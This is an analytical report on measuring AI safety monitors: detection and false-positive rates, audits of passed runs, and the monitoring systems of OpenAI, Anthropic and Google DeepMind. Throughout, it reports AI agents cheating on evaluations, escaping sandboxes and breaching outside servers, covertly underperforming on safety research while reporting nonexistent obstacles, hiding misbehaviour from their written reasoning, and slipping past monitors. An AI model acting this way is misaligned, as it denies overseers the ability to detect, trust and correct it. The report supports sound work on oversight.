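| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 of 108 | 23 of 129 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 77 of 106 | 5 of 128 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73 of 108 | 80 of 129 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 of 108 | 59 of 129 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 46 of 108 | 21 of 129 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 42 of 108 | 13 of 129 | 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37 of 108 | 34 of 129 | 0.540 |

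(Fable 5 gave no valid verdict on three solutions.)

The table lists the eight monitors from highest to lowest detection rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash comes first, but it has the lowest balanced accuracy. Its confidence scores gave an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than random scores would. The paper warns that ranking the monitors by detection rate alone would put this one at the top.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.3, in the middle of the table, have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Grok caught 4 more errors and raised 8 more false alarms. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how common errors are where the monitor will be used, so readers need the counts as well as the balanced accuracy.

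Each question appears three times in the test, once for each model that solved it, and a hard question tends to be hard in all three solutions. The researchers therefore resampled whole questions, drawing 79 at random with repeats allowed and keeping all the solutions to each. They did this 2,000 times, recalculating the results each time. The observed mean balanced accuracy was 0.637, and the middle 95% of the recalculated means ran from 0.605 to 0.666. This interval accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for the choice of monitors. A panel without the two strongest monitors would have had a much lower mean.

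### Twenty-four hidden errors

For AI safety, the most interesting solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They outwardly resemble reward hacking because the result is acceptable but the process isn't. The researchers found 24 of them, so this part of the study is a small test, like the test of Detector A.

A monitor can miss every error in such a small group and still get a high overall score. For example, a monitor that compares the final answer with an answer key and ignores the reasoning would catch all 83 solutions with a wrong answer, flag none of the clean ones and miss all 24 hidden errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* calculates this monitor's balanced accuracy as 0.888, which is higher than any figure in the table above.

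Looking at the 24 on their own solves that problem but loses the false alarms. The paper says that groups made up only of failures "support recall but not specificity", specificity being the share of clean cases passed. The clean solutions are in the same study, however, so the two halves can go back together. For the average of the eight monitors, they come out roughly like this:

| | Hidden errors caught | Clean solutions flagged |
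|---|---|---|
| Without an answer key | 12.5 of 24 | 45 of 129 |
| With the answer key | 10.5 of 24 | 31 of 129 |

In the first column, the monitors caught two fewer cases when they had the answer key. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 19.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.0, so the decline could be chance. The second column suggests that the key made the monitors more likely to pass any solution that ended in the right answer, so they lost some catches but avoided a larger number of false alarms. Their balanced accuracy on solutions with a correct answer rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

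The averages can't be split back into eight separate tables, and they don't show whether the monitors missed the same solutions. But the earlier table shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed only 3 errors of any kind, so without the key it must have caught at least 21 of the 24 hidden ones. A report on those 24 cases alone could have given a detection rate of at least 87.5% without showing that the monitor also flagged 119 of 129 clean solutions.

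Even these 24 cases are a mixture. In eight, the error occurred in an attempt that the model abandoned or later repaired. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven had a slip in arithmetic or algebra that was too small to affect the answer. Only two had a main argument that failed, with the model reaching the right answer by luck. Average detection on those two fell from 87.5% (14 of 16 verdicts) without the key to 56.2% (9 of 16) with it. The researchers sensibly decline to interpret this drop, since all the verdicts are on the same two solutions.

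### When only the flags are known

Some tests check a monitor on failures but publish neither its detection rate nor its false-positive count. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language-model monitor that looks for cheating in the institute's cyber-security tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the task. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The write-up doesn't report the number of examples, the miss rate or how many clean runs the monitor flagged.

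It does say how many runs the monitor flagged, in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article on a technology news site, puts the figure for GPT-5.4 at 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. That fills in only the bottom line:

| GPT-5.4 | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Clean runs | unknown | unknown | unknown |
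| All runs | 67 | 408 | 475 |

AISI advises readers to treat such figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. This is right if the monitor missed more cheating runs than it wrongly flagged clean ones. Otherwise the true figure is lower than 14.1%. Let *q* be the share of runs flagged, and let π, *D* and *F* stand for the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate as before. The flags consist of real catches and false alarms, so

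*q* = π*D* + (1 − π)*F*

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

If the monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, GPT-5.4 cheated in about 16.6% of its runs, and the published figure is too low. If it catches the same share but wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, GPT-5.4 cheated in about 12.1%, and the published figure is too high. Missed cheating and false flags cancel out at a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. AISI's staff worked to keep false alarms down, so the rate may well be lower than that, but nobody outside AISI can check without the false-positive count.

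The same problem affects comparisons between models. The Decoder reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, about half of GPT-5.4's figure. That gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) could come entirely from one model's habits looking more suspicious to the monitor.

Checking a monitor against cheating that people found by hand may also underestimate its miss rate, because people tend to find the obvious cases, which a monitor will probably find too. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, raises this objection to a similar check at OpenAI.

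### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Studies of detectors that read a model's activations often report accuracy. *Caught in the Act* tested whether such detectors could separate deceptive arguments from honest ones, written by models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy was no better than chance with the smallest models, 70% to 80% with models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% with versions of those larger models trained to reason at length.

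An accuracy of 90% doesn't show how the errors divide between missed failures and false alarms. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the false-positive rate first, as METR did at 5%. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) also fixed this rate first when testing monitors for reward hacking on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that researchers made unsolvable so that an agent can pass only by cheating.

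Each monitor ran first with ordinary instructions, which already told it to look for cheating, and then with six real examples of cheating added to the prompt. The figures are averages over runs by three agents.

| Monitor | AUROC, without and with examples | Detection rate at 5% false positives, without and with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619, 0.684 | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679, 0.712 | 36.3%, 43.7% |
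| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905, 0.907 | 70.6%, 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967, 0.926 | 86.0%, 58.0% |

GPT-4o-mini ranked cheating runs above clean ones more often than chance, and the examples improved its AUROC. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught none of the cheating runs, probably because it gave its highest score to more than 5% of the clean runs.

The examples improved one measure but not the other for GPT-5.4-nano, and worsened both for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC still looked excellent at 0.926, but the share of cheating runs it missed tripled, from 14% to 42%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong monitor can already recognise cheating and that the examples may narrow its focus to a few patterns.

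A fixed false-positive rate holds only for the clean runs on which the researchers fixed it. Here, those are runs that the benchmark labels as free of reward hacking, and agents working on impossible tasks may do stranger things than agents doing routine office work. A monitor that flags 5% of these runs could flag 1% or 15% of the company's runs. METR's 5% rate is for a different set of clean runs, so the two studies' detection rates are not directly comparable, even though the column heading is the same.

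Fixing the false-positive rate also takes many clean cases. With only 40, a 5% rate is two false positives. The threshold then depends on the scores of two or three of those cases, and the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

### How much a reviewer has to read

These tests can include only failures that someone already knew to look for. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the risk with some coding tests where agents found the correct solution in the project's version history and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the search through the history as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report about the loophole.

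Their tool, called Hodoscope, therefore gives no verdicts. It puts agents' actions in an order for a person to read, with the most distinctive ones first. A language model first summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details such as file names. The tool then turns the summaries into points on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together, and estimates how densely each group of runs fills each part of it. A group might be all the runs by one model. For group *g* at point *p*, with *K* groups in all, the tool calculates

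Δ(*p*) = density of *g* at *p* − average density of the other *K* − 1 groups at *p*

A high value means this group does something there that the others rarely do. The tool picks its next action by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already picked, so that the reader doesn't see similar actions repeatedly.

The researchers measured how far down the list the first confirmed failure appeared. They tested the tool on three sets of runs with known loopholes, using strict rules to decide what counted as a failure, and repeated each test ten times on random halves of the data. Average positions were as follows:

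| Set of runs | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, with runs by MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, with runs by GPT-5 | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with runs by iQuest-Coder | 3 | 4 | 29 |

This measure is practical because it counts the actions a reviewer has to read. Like precision, it depends on the base rate. If a list of *N* actions contains *k* failures in random order, the first failure appears on average at position (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1), which is roughly one divided by the base rate. On ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of the actions were failures, and a reviewer reading in random order needed 91 actions to find the first. If 1 action in 1,000 were a failure, that reviewer would need nearly 1,000, and the results don't show how many more a reviewer using Hodoscope would need.

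For comparison with an ordinary detector, A raises about 92 real alarms and 7,490 false ones at the company, so a reviewer who opened them in random order would reach the first real failure after about 82. Each of those is a whole transcript, though, while Hodoscope's reader looks at single actions.

The position of the first failure doesn't show how many others are further down. Zhong and colleagues chose not to calculate precision and recall, since the tool only suggests things to look at. One confirmed case can be enough for their purpose, as it was for the loophole they found with the tool in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite missing code. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. A company that has to stop every deletion of a production database benefits much less from finding the first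 one quickly.

The positions in the table also make the tool look somewhat better than it is. They count only actions within the group that contained the loophole, and a reviewer who didn't know which model to suspect would have to look through several groups. The tool needs at least two groups to compare, and it loses most of its advantage if misbehavior is equally common in all of them. A failure that happens in only one run may not form a visible cluster, which is a serious limit for monitoring because the worst failures may be the rarest.

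### How the choice of cases sets the result

The results of Yang and colleagues show how far the cases alone can move both rates. DeepSeek-V3, when it had to quote evidence, missed almost none of the safety violations and 37% of the sycophancy cases. Among the clean cases, it flagged 15% of those in the sycophancy category and 74% of those in the specification-gaming category. Someone could build two tests from this material:

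| Test of DeepSeek-V3 with the same prompt | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from safety violations, clean cases from sycophancy | over 99% | 15% |
| Failures from sycophancy, clean cases from specification gaming | 63% | 74% |

The monitor looks useful in the first test but does worse than random flagging in the second. The benchmark's pairs prevent this particular mixture, but it can still occur in a test that takes its failures from one source and its clean runs from another.

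Easy clean cases can make a false-positive count look better than it will be in use, as with Abbasi and colleagues' classifier. Clean cases can also be too hard. In the specification-gaming category, a response is clean if the model does the job properly despite the temptation the researchers added. A monitor that reads the task will probably still see the bonus or the invitation to cheat, which most office work doesn't contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 58% false-positive rate may therefore overstate its rate in ordinary runs, but correcting it would require a sample of those runs.

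The information given with a case can affect a monitor's verdict as much as the case itself. In one experiment in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the researchers took 50 clean solutions and told seven monitors that a wrong answer to the question was known to be correct. The share of these same solutions that was flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in most of the new flags, the monitor claimed to have found an error in a specific step of the reasoning. A mistake in the answer key could cause this by accident in any test that gives monitors the key. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the key before using it.

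Training a monitor on one kind of failure can make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on examples of insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, it missed 0.3% of the failures and flagged 2.9% of the clean programs. But on specification gaming in code, the share of failures it missed rose from 43.3% before the training to 89.9% after. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would not see this decline.

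Synthetic failures add a further uncertainty because test results can depend on how the failures were produced. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the method used.

Builders of a benchmark also tend to remove doubtful cases. Yang and colleagues kept a specification-gaming case only if two reviewers agreed that the model was gaming the task and the clean version was clearly different. They had good reason, since it is often impossible to tell whether poor work shows cheating or incompetence. But a monitor in use will also meet doubtful cases, and it will probably miss more failures and raise more false alarms on them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* kept its disputed solutions, and its author decided how to label them, including 16 of the 24 hidden errors. This keeps the hard cases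 in the test, but another expert might label them differently.

A test with equal numbers of failures and clean cases inflates precision. Precision in such a test is *D*/(*D* + *F*), so even a detector that flags everything gets 50%. Detector A would get 92%, compared with 79% in its own test. Yang and colleagues don't report precision for AutoMonitor-Bench, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the evidence prompt would get 62% on it. With the same detection and false-positive rates at the company, it would raise 93 real alarms and about 57,900 false ones, a precision of 0.16%.

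## What reports from deployed monitors show

A company that monitors its own agents doesn't know beforehand which runs contain failures, and it usually finds out only if the monitor raises an alarm and somebody investigates. The company can therefore count false alarms on real work, which laboratory testers can rarely do. But when the monitor misses a failure, the records usually show the run as clean.

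### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets a more reliable check. If doctors take biopsies only from patients with a suspicious scan, they learn how many of those scans were wrong, but a patient whose tumour didn't show up on the scan looks healthy in the data.

Suppose a company's monitor flags 500 of 200,000 runs. Staff investigate all 500 and confirm that 20 contain failures.

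| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | unknown | unknown |
| Clean runs | 480 | unknown | unknown |
| All runs | 500 | 199,500 | 200,000 |

Precision is 20/500, or 4%. The company also knows its false-positive rate almost exactly, without knowing the number of clean runs. If the monitor missed no failures, it flagged 480 of 199,980 clean runs, or 0.240%. If it missed 1,000 failures, it flagged 480 of 198,980, or 0.241%. The detection rate, however, is 100% in the first case and 2% in the second.

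An analyst who used only the investigated runs would get both rates badly wrong. The monitor flagged all 500 of those runs, so its detection rate would appear to be 20/20 and its false-positive rate 480/480.

Even the counts in the flagged column depend on how accurately staff investigated each alert. If they wrongly dismissed 10 real failures among the 480 supposed false alarms, the true precision was 6%, and the company failed to act on a third of the failures its monitor had found.

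### Auditing the runs that raised no alarm

To estimate how many failures the monitor missed, the company can review a random sample of the runs it passed. Suppose reviewers read about 10,000 runs, 5% of all those the monitor passed, and find no failures.

Each missed failure had a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of *M* missed failures is 0.95ᴹ, which drops to about 5% when *M* is 58. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, since 3/10,000 of 199,500 runs is about 60. The monitor may therefore have missed about 60 failures while catching 20, so its detection rate could be as low as 25%.

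The audit of 10,000 transcripts established that at most about 1 in 3,300 of the passed runs contain failures. But the monitor's confirmed catches amount to only 1 in 10,000 runs, so it could still be missing more failures than it catches.

If the reviewers had found one failure, it would suggest that the monitor missed about 20, because they read only one in 20 of the passed runs. The estimated detection rate would be 20 of 40, or 50%. An estimate based on one failure is very rough, and up to about 92 missed failures would fit the result, for a detection rate of 18%. A common mistake would be to add the one failure to the 20 the monitor caught and report a detection rate of 20 of 21, or 95%. That counts the failures in all of the flagged runs but in only a twentieth of the passed runs.

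A stronger claim about detection requires a much larger audit. The table assumes the monitor caught 20 failures, the audit finds none, and a person takes 27.5 minutes to label each transcript, which is the lower estimate used earlier.

| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Passed runs to review | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| detection rate of at least 25% | about 9,600 | 4,400 |
| at least 50% | about 26,500 | 12,200 |
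| at least 80% | about 78,400 | 35,900 |
| at least 90% | about 126,000 | 57,800 |

To support the last claim, reviewers would have to read nearly two-thirds of the runs the monitor passed. Audits give a tighter bound on the detection rate when failures are more common. If the monitor had caught 200 failures instead of 20, the same clean audit of 10,000 runs would put its detection rate above about 77%.

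Reviewers may prefer to concentrate on runs that nearly set off the alarm. Suppose they read the 5,000 passed runs with the highest scores and a random 4,975 of the other 194,500. They will probably find more failures this way, but if they find none among the lower-scoring runs, those runs could still contain about 115 failures. This limit is higher than the one from the simple random sample because fewer of the reviews went to lower-scoring runs.

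Companies are likely to use AI models for much of this reading because it takes many hours. But a model that overlooks failures weakens the audit. If it recognised only half of the failures it read, the monitor could have missed about 118 failures even if the audit found none, and the monitor's detection rate could be as low as 14%.

### OpenAI's first five months

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read each agent's actions and written reasoning. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the system. No real conversation triggered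 an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Flagged as moderate or worse | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Clean runs | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| All runs | about 1,000 | tens of millions | tens of millions |

These figures fill in only the bottom row, but they put an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If there were 20 million trajectories and all 1,000 alerts were false, the monitor would have flagged about 1 clean run in 20,000. The true rate would be lower, since some alerts were presumably real. The limit is less certain because OpenAI counted the total in trajectories and the alerts in conversations. If a typical conversation contained 20 trajectories, the limit would be 1 in 1,000 conversations.

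OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how many failures its monitor missed. The small number of alerts could therefore mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehavior.

The same doubt applies to the lack of any alerts at the highest level. If the monitor has an independent 1 in 2 chance of catching each case of scheming, a record of no alerts is compatible with at most 4 cases. With a 1 in 10 chance, it is compatible with as many as 28 cases, and with a 1 in 100 chance, nearly 300. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, though, since a method that got past the monitor once would be likely to work again. OpenAI's record is therefore decent evidence against frequent, obvious scheming but weak evidence against scheming that its monitor can't recognise.

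OpenAI's best evidence about missed failures was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. GovAI objected that employees may notice only the obvious cases. Suppose agents caused 60 obvious failures and 40 subtle ones, and the monitor caught all of the obvious failures and 10 of the subtle ones. If employees reported 15 of the obvious failures, the monitor would have flagged all 15, but its overall detection rate would be 70%, and it would have missed three-quarters of the subtle failures.

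The number of reports matters too. If the reports were a random sample of failures, flagging 3 of 3 would show only that the monitor's detection rate was above about 37%, while flagging 300 of 300 would show that it was above 99%.

### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a larger system, with four automated layers between an agent's work and a human responder. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, explains how the layers fit together. The first is a set of probes on the model's activations, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. When the probes flag a case, a model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code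 to check what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI's probes may overlook unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the company sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.

That sample adds little protection by itself. If the probes caught 90% of failures, the sample would raise the share reaching the next layer to 90.5%. It is mainly useful because it allows an audit like the one in the calculation above. But another model reviews the sample first, so the audit can reveal only failures that the probes missed and the model recognised. If both tend to overlook the same subtle behaviour, the audit will not reveal it.

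The sample also leaves out some of the most important work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. This should catch more failures because the model reads everything, but estimating what it misses would take a separate sample of the runs it passes.

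OpenAI says its checks include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Diario TI notes that the text of OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI does report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two other versions, Terra and Luna, though it attributes part of this advantage to having optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. That description could fit detection rates of 40% against 20%, or 95% against 80%.

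False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use the system. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off such alerts for internal Codex traffic. So a failure at night may count as a detection even though nobody looks at it until morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would reduce the harm from a late response, but each false alarm at night could then stop legitimate work.

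### Replaying one incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on those evaluations, so they would have missed this failure even if they detected every failure in the work they did cover.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. Diario TI reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this reconstruction.

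The replay is a useful check on a known weakness, because if the new system had raised no alert, OpenAI would have learned that its repairs were inadequate. An alert also shows that the parts of the system work together on a long, messy record, which short synthetic transcripts may not test. The timing of the alert matters too, because 30 hours is long enough for someone to intervene.

However, the replay tested the system on only one case, which it caught. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Counting each agent separately wouldn't help much, because the agents were coordinating their work. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay has the same weakness as a threshold chosen on the test cases. A similar attack that OpenAI had never seen would be a harder test.

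A replay of a failure also contains no clean runs, so it does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms. A system that raised false alarms at random, averaging two an hour, would raise at least one in a given half-hour about 63% of the time. OpenAI's alert may well have been specific to the escape, but readers would need to know how many other alerts the system sends the same team on an ordinary day to judge how much attention it would have received.

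A real case in September avoids some of these problems. During a training run, a model used DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to get out of an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nobody had chosen the incident in advance for a demonstration, and the human response was real. But the incident became public because someone caught it, so it can't show how often similar escapes go undetected.

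### Gaps in coverage

Some of the missing failures may come from traffic that no monitor read. In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested the system for three weeks in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. They tested the version used before the expansion, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems they found.

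Coverage limits the overall detection rate. If a monitor reads 90% of runs and catches 90% of the failures in them, it catches 81% of all failures, assuming failures are equally common in the unread runs. They might be more common there, particularly if unusual work is more likely both to go wrong and to go unmonitored.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares the three companies' public accounts of their monitoring, reports that Anthropic reviews a 0.2% sample of part of its traffic. The incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cyber-security evaluations happened in that part. If 10 runs in such traffic contain failures, the chance that a 0.2% sample includes any of them is about 2%. Even if the reviewer made no mistakes, a sample with no failures would be compatible with about 1,500 failures in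 the traffic it was drawn from.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors operate, but Diario TI notes that the report gives no percentages. The article also describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company did not discover until 28 September, 72 days later. A count made in August would have left this failure out, so the reported number of missed failures in a recent period is likely to grow after the first report.

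### Failures that people noticed first

Monitors sometimes miss a whole group of failures. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on the model. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

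In March, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. In this later case, employees found failures that the monitors mostly missed. The models and monitors had changed in the meantime, so the March monitor may have been good at catching what employees noticed then. But these failures are the kind GovAI's objection was about, because each session could pass for ordinary poor work.

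OpenAI then tested for the behaviour by giving Astra otherwise matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work on the model's capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. A monitor that reads one session at a time may be unable to detect such a difference, because a capable model also does badly on some honest attempts.

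For the same reason, it's difficult to enter these sessions in a two-by-two table. The experiment is evidence of underperformance across many tasks, but it doesn't identify which sessions would have gone better under a different description. The motive is also uncertain. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model might consider the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. A company that counts only deliberate sabotage as a failure might label these sessions differently from one that counts any hidden lack of effort.

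### When the number of flags changes

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, combines fixed tests, observations from training and deployment, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It explains that fixed tests can't supply the base rate of misbehaviour in real use because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the tests would have overestimated misbehaviour in production. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

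OpenAI also tracks misalignment flags during training to identify new behaviour and notice when old problems return. This can work even if the exact detection rate is unknown, as long as the rate stays about the same. Suppose 400 of 100,000 runs contain failures, and a monitor catches 300 of them and wrongly flags about 200 clean runs, for a total of about 500 flags. If training halves the number of failures, the monitor will catch 150 and raise about 350 flags in total.

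But the number of flags during training would fall just as far if there were still 400 failures and the model had become harder to catch, so that the monitor found only 150 of them. OpenAI has reason to worry about this. Diario TI reports that the company doesn't lower a model's reward when a training sample sets off the monitors, because earlier research found that models can learn to hide bad behaviour from their written reasoning while continuing it. OpenAI also says that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

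To tell the two situations apart, the company could run a fixed set of known failures through the monitor at each stage, or audit a random sample of passed runs. The fixed set would show whether the monitor had changed, but only the audit could show that the model had found new ways to misbehave. A 5% audit would probably need many failures in the traffic to show a clear trend.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google

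Anthropic has published more precise figures for a monitor that looks for misuse by customers rather than failures by the AI system, though the arithmetic is the same. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation just after it has replied. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

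On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so if a label is wrong, a correct self-assessment may be counted as an error.

Suppose 1,250 conversations involve real misuse and the stronger classifier finds 1,000 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000. It may also flag any number of the other 250, so its true detection rate is between 62% and 82%. Each of those extra catches would appear in the published results as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of catch happens in practice, with self-assessment revealing large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

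The 1% rate would still matter a great deal in use. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The priority scores might help reviewers sort such a long list, and the higher figure for high-priority cases suggests that self-assessment is better at finding the conversations the stronger classifier rates most urgent.

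A METR finding about Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how much a detection rate can depend on what the monitor reads. Diario TI reports that, in one incident involving the Claude model Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning may have contained a justification that the monitor accepted. Without an explanation of why the agent acted, the monitor might also flag many more ordinary actions.

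The detection rate here also depends on whether it is measured per action or per incident. If one alarm were enough to stop the agent and the verdicts were independent, a monitor that flagged 1% of bad actions would have a 63% chance of catching an incident with 100 of them. In practice, the verdicts may not be independent, because one persuasive explanation could affect all of them.

METR concluded in its October review of Anthropic's risk report that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards. A monitor that misses many failures could therefore become inadequate when the company deploys a more capable model.

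A prototype monitor at Google DeepMind reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, according to Diario TI, and most of the events it flagged reflected misunderstandings or excessive eagerness by the agent, with no adversarial intent. If the monitor's purpose is to find agents that are working against the company, most of its flags were false and its precision was below 50%. But an overeager agent can also delete files or bypass a restriction, and a monitor for unauthorised actions should catch it. The monitor's precision could therefore be high or low, depending on what the company counts as a failure. DeepMind's plan proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time.

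### Checking a judge for false positives

Outside researchers who study real sessions face the same difficulty. The study of 8,600 coding sessions mentioned earlier estimated that agents severely evaded oversight in 1.9% of the sessions in its public dataset. These sessions had no answer key, so the researchers relied on a language model, Claude Opus 5, to judge them.

The researchers took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases. They first ran the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, checked severe flags by hand and rewrote the instructions where necessary. They also compared the judge's verdicts with people's labels on a small set of sessions. For each severe flag, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the original verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the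 instructions again.

The formula applied earlier to AISI's cheating figures shows why this was a sensible use of their time. If the final procedure caught 80% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate of severe evasion would be about 1.1%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the true rate would be about 2.3%.

The second model could remove flags but not add them, so it couldn't recover missed cases. The 100 random sessions were too few to measure how many cases were missed. At a rate of 1.9%, a sample of that size would contain about two severe cases on average, and about 15% of such samples would contain none. The small labelled set could have revealed some misses, but the evidence still better supports reading the published 1.9% as the rate of severe cases found than as an estimate of the rate at which they occurred.

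### What outsiders have asked companies to measure

GovAI argues that outsiders can't assess how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring works from what the companies publish. Both companies test monitors on synthetic attacks, but GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag an attack without reporting how often a flagged attack reaches a human reviewer. A later filter may discard it before a reviewer sees it. If monitors flagged 95% of attacks and filters discarded one in five of those, 76% of all attacks would reach a reviewer.

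GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

- Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
- Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
- Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
- Report the time between an attack and its detection.
- Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

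Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that someone acts on. If monitors cover 90% of outputs, 80% of attacks in monitored traffic reach a person, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, that share is 54%. This estimate is much more useful than the first monitor's flag rate, but, as GovAI says, it is informative only if the synthetic attacks are realistic.

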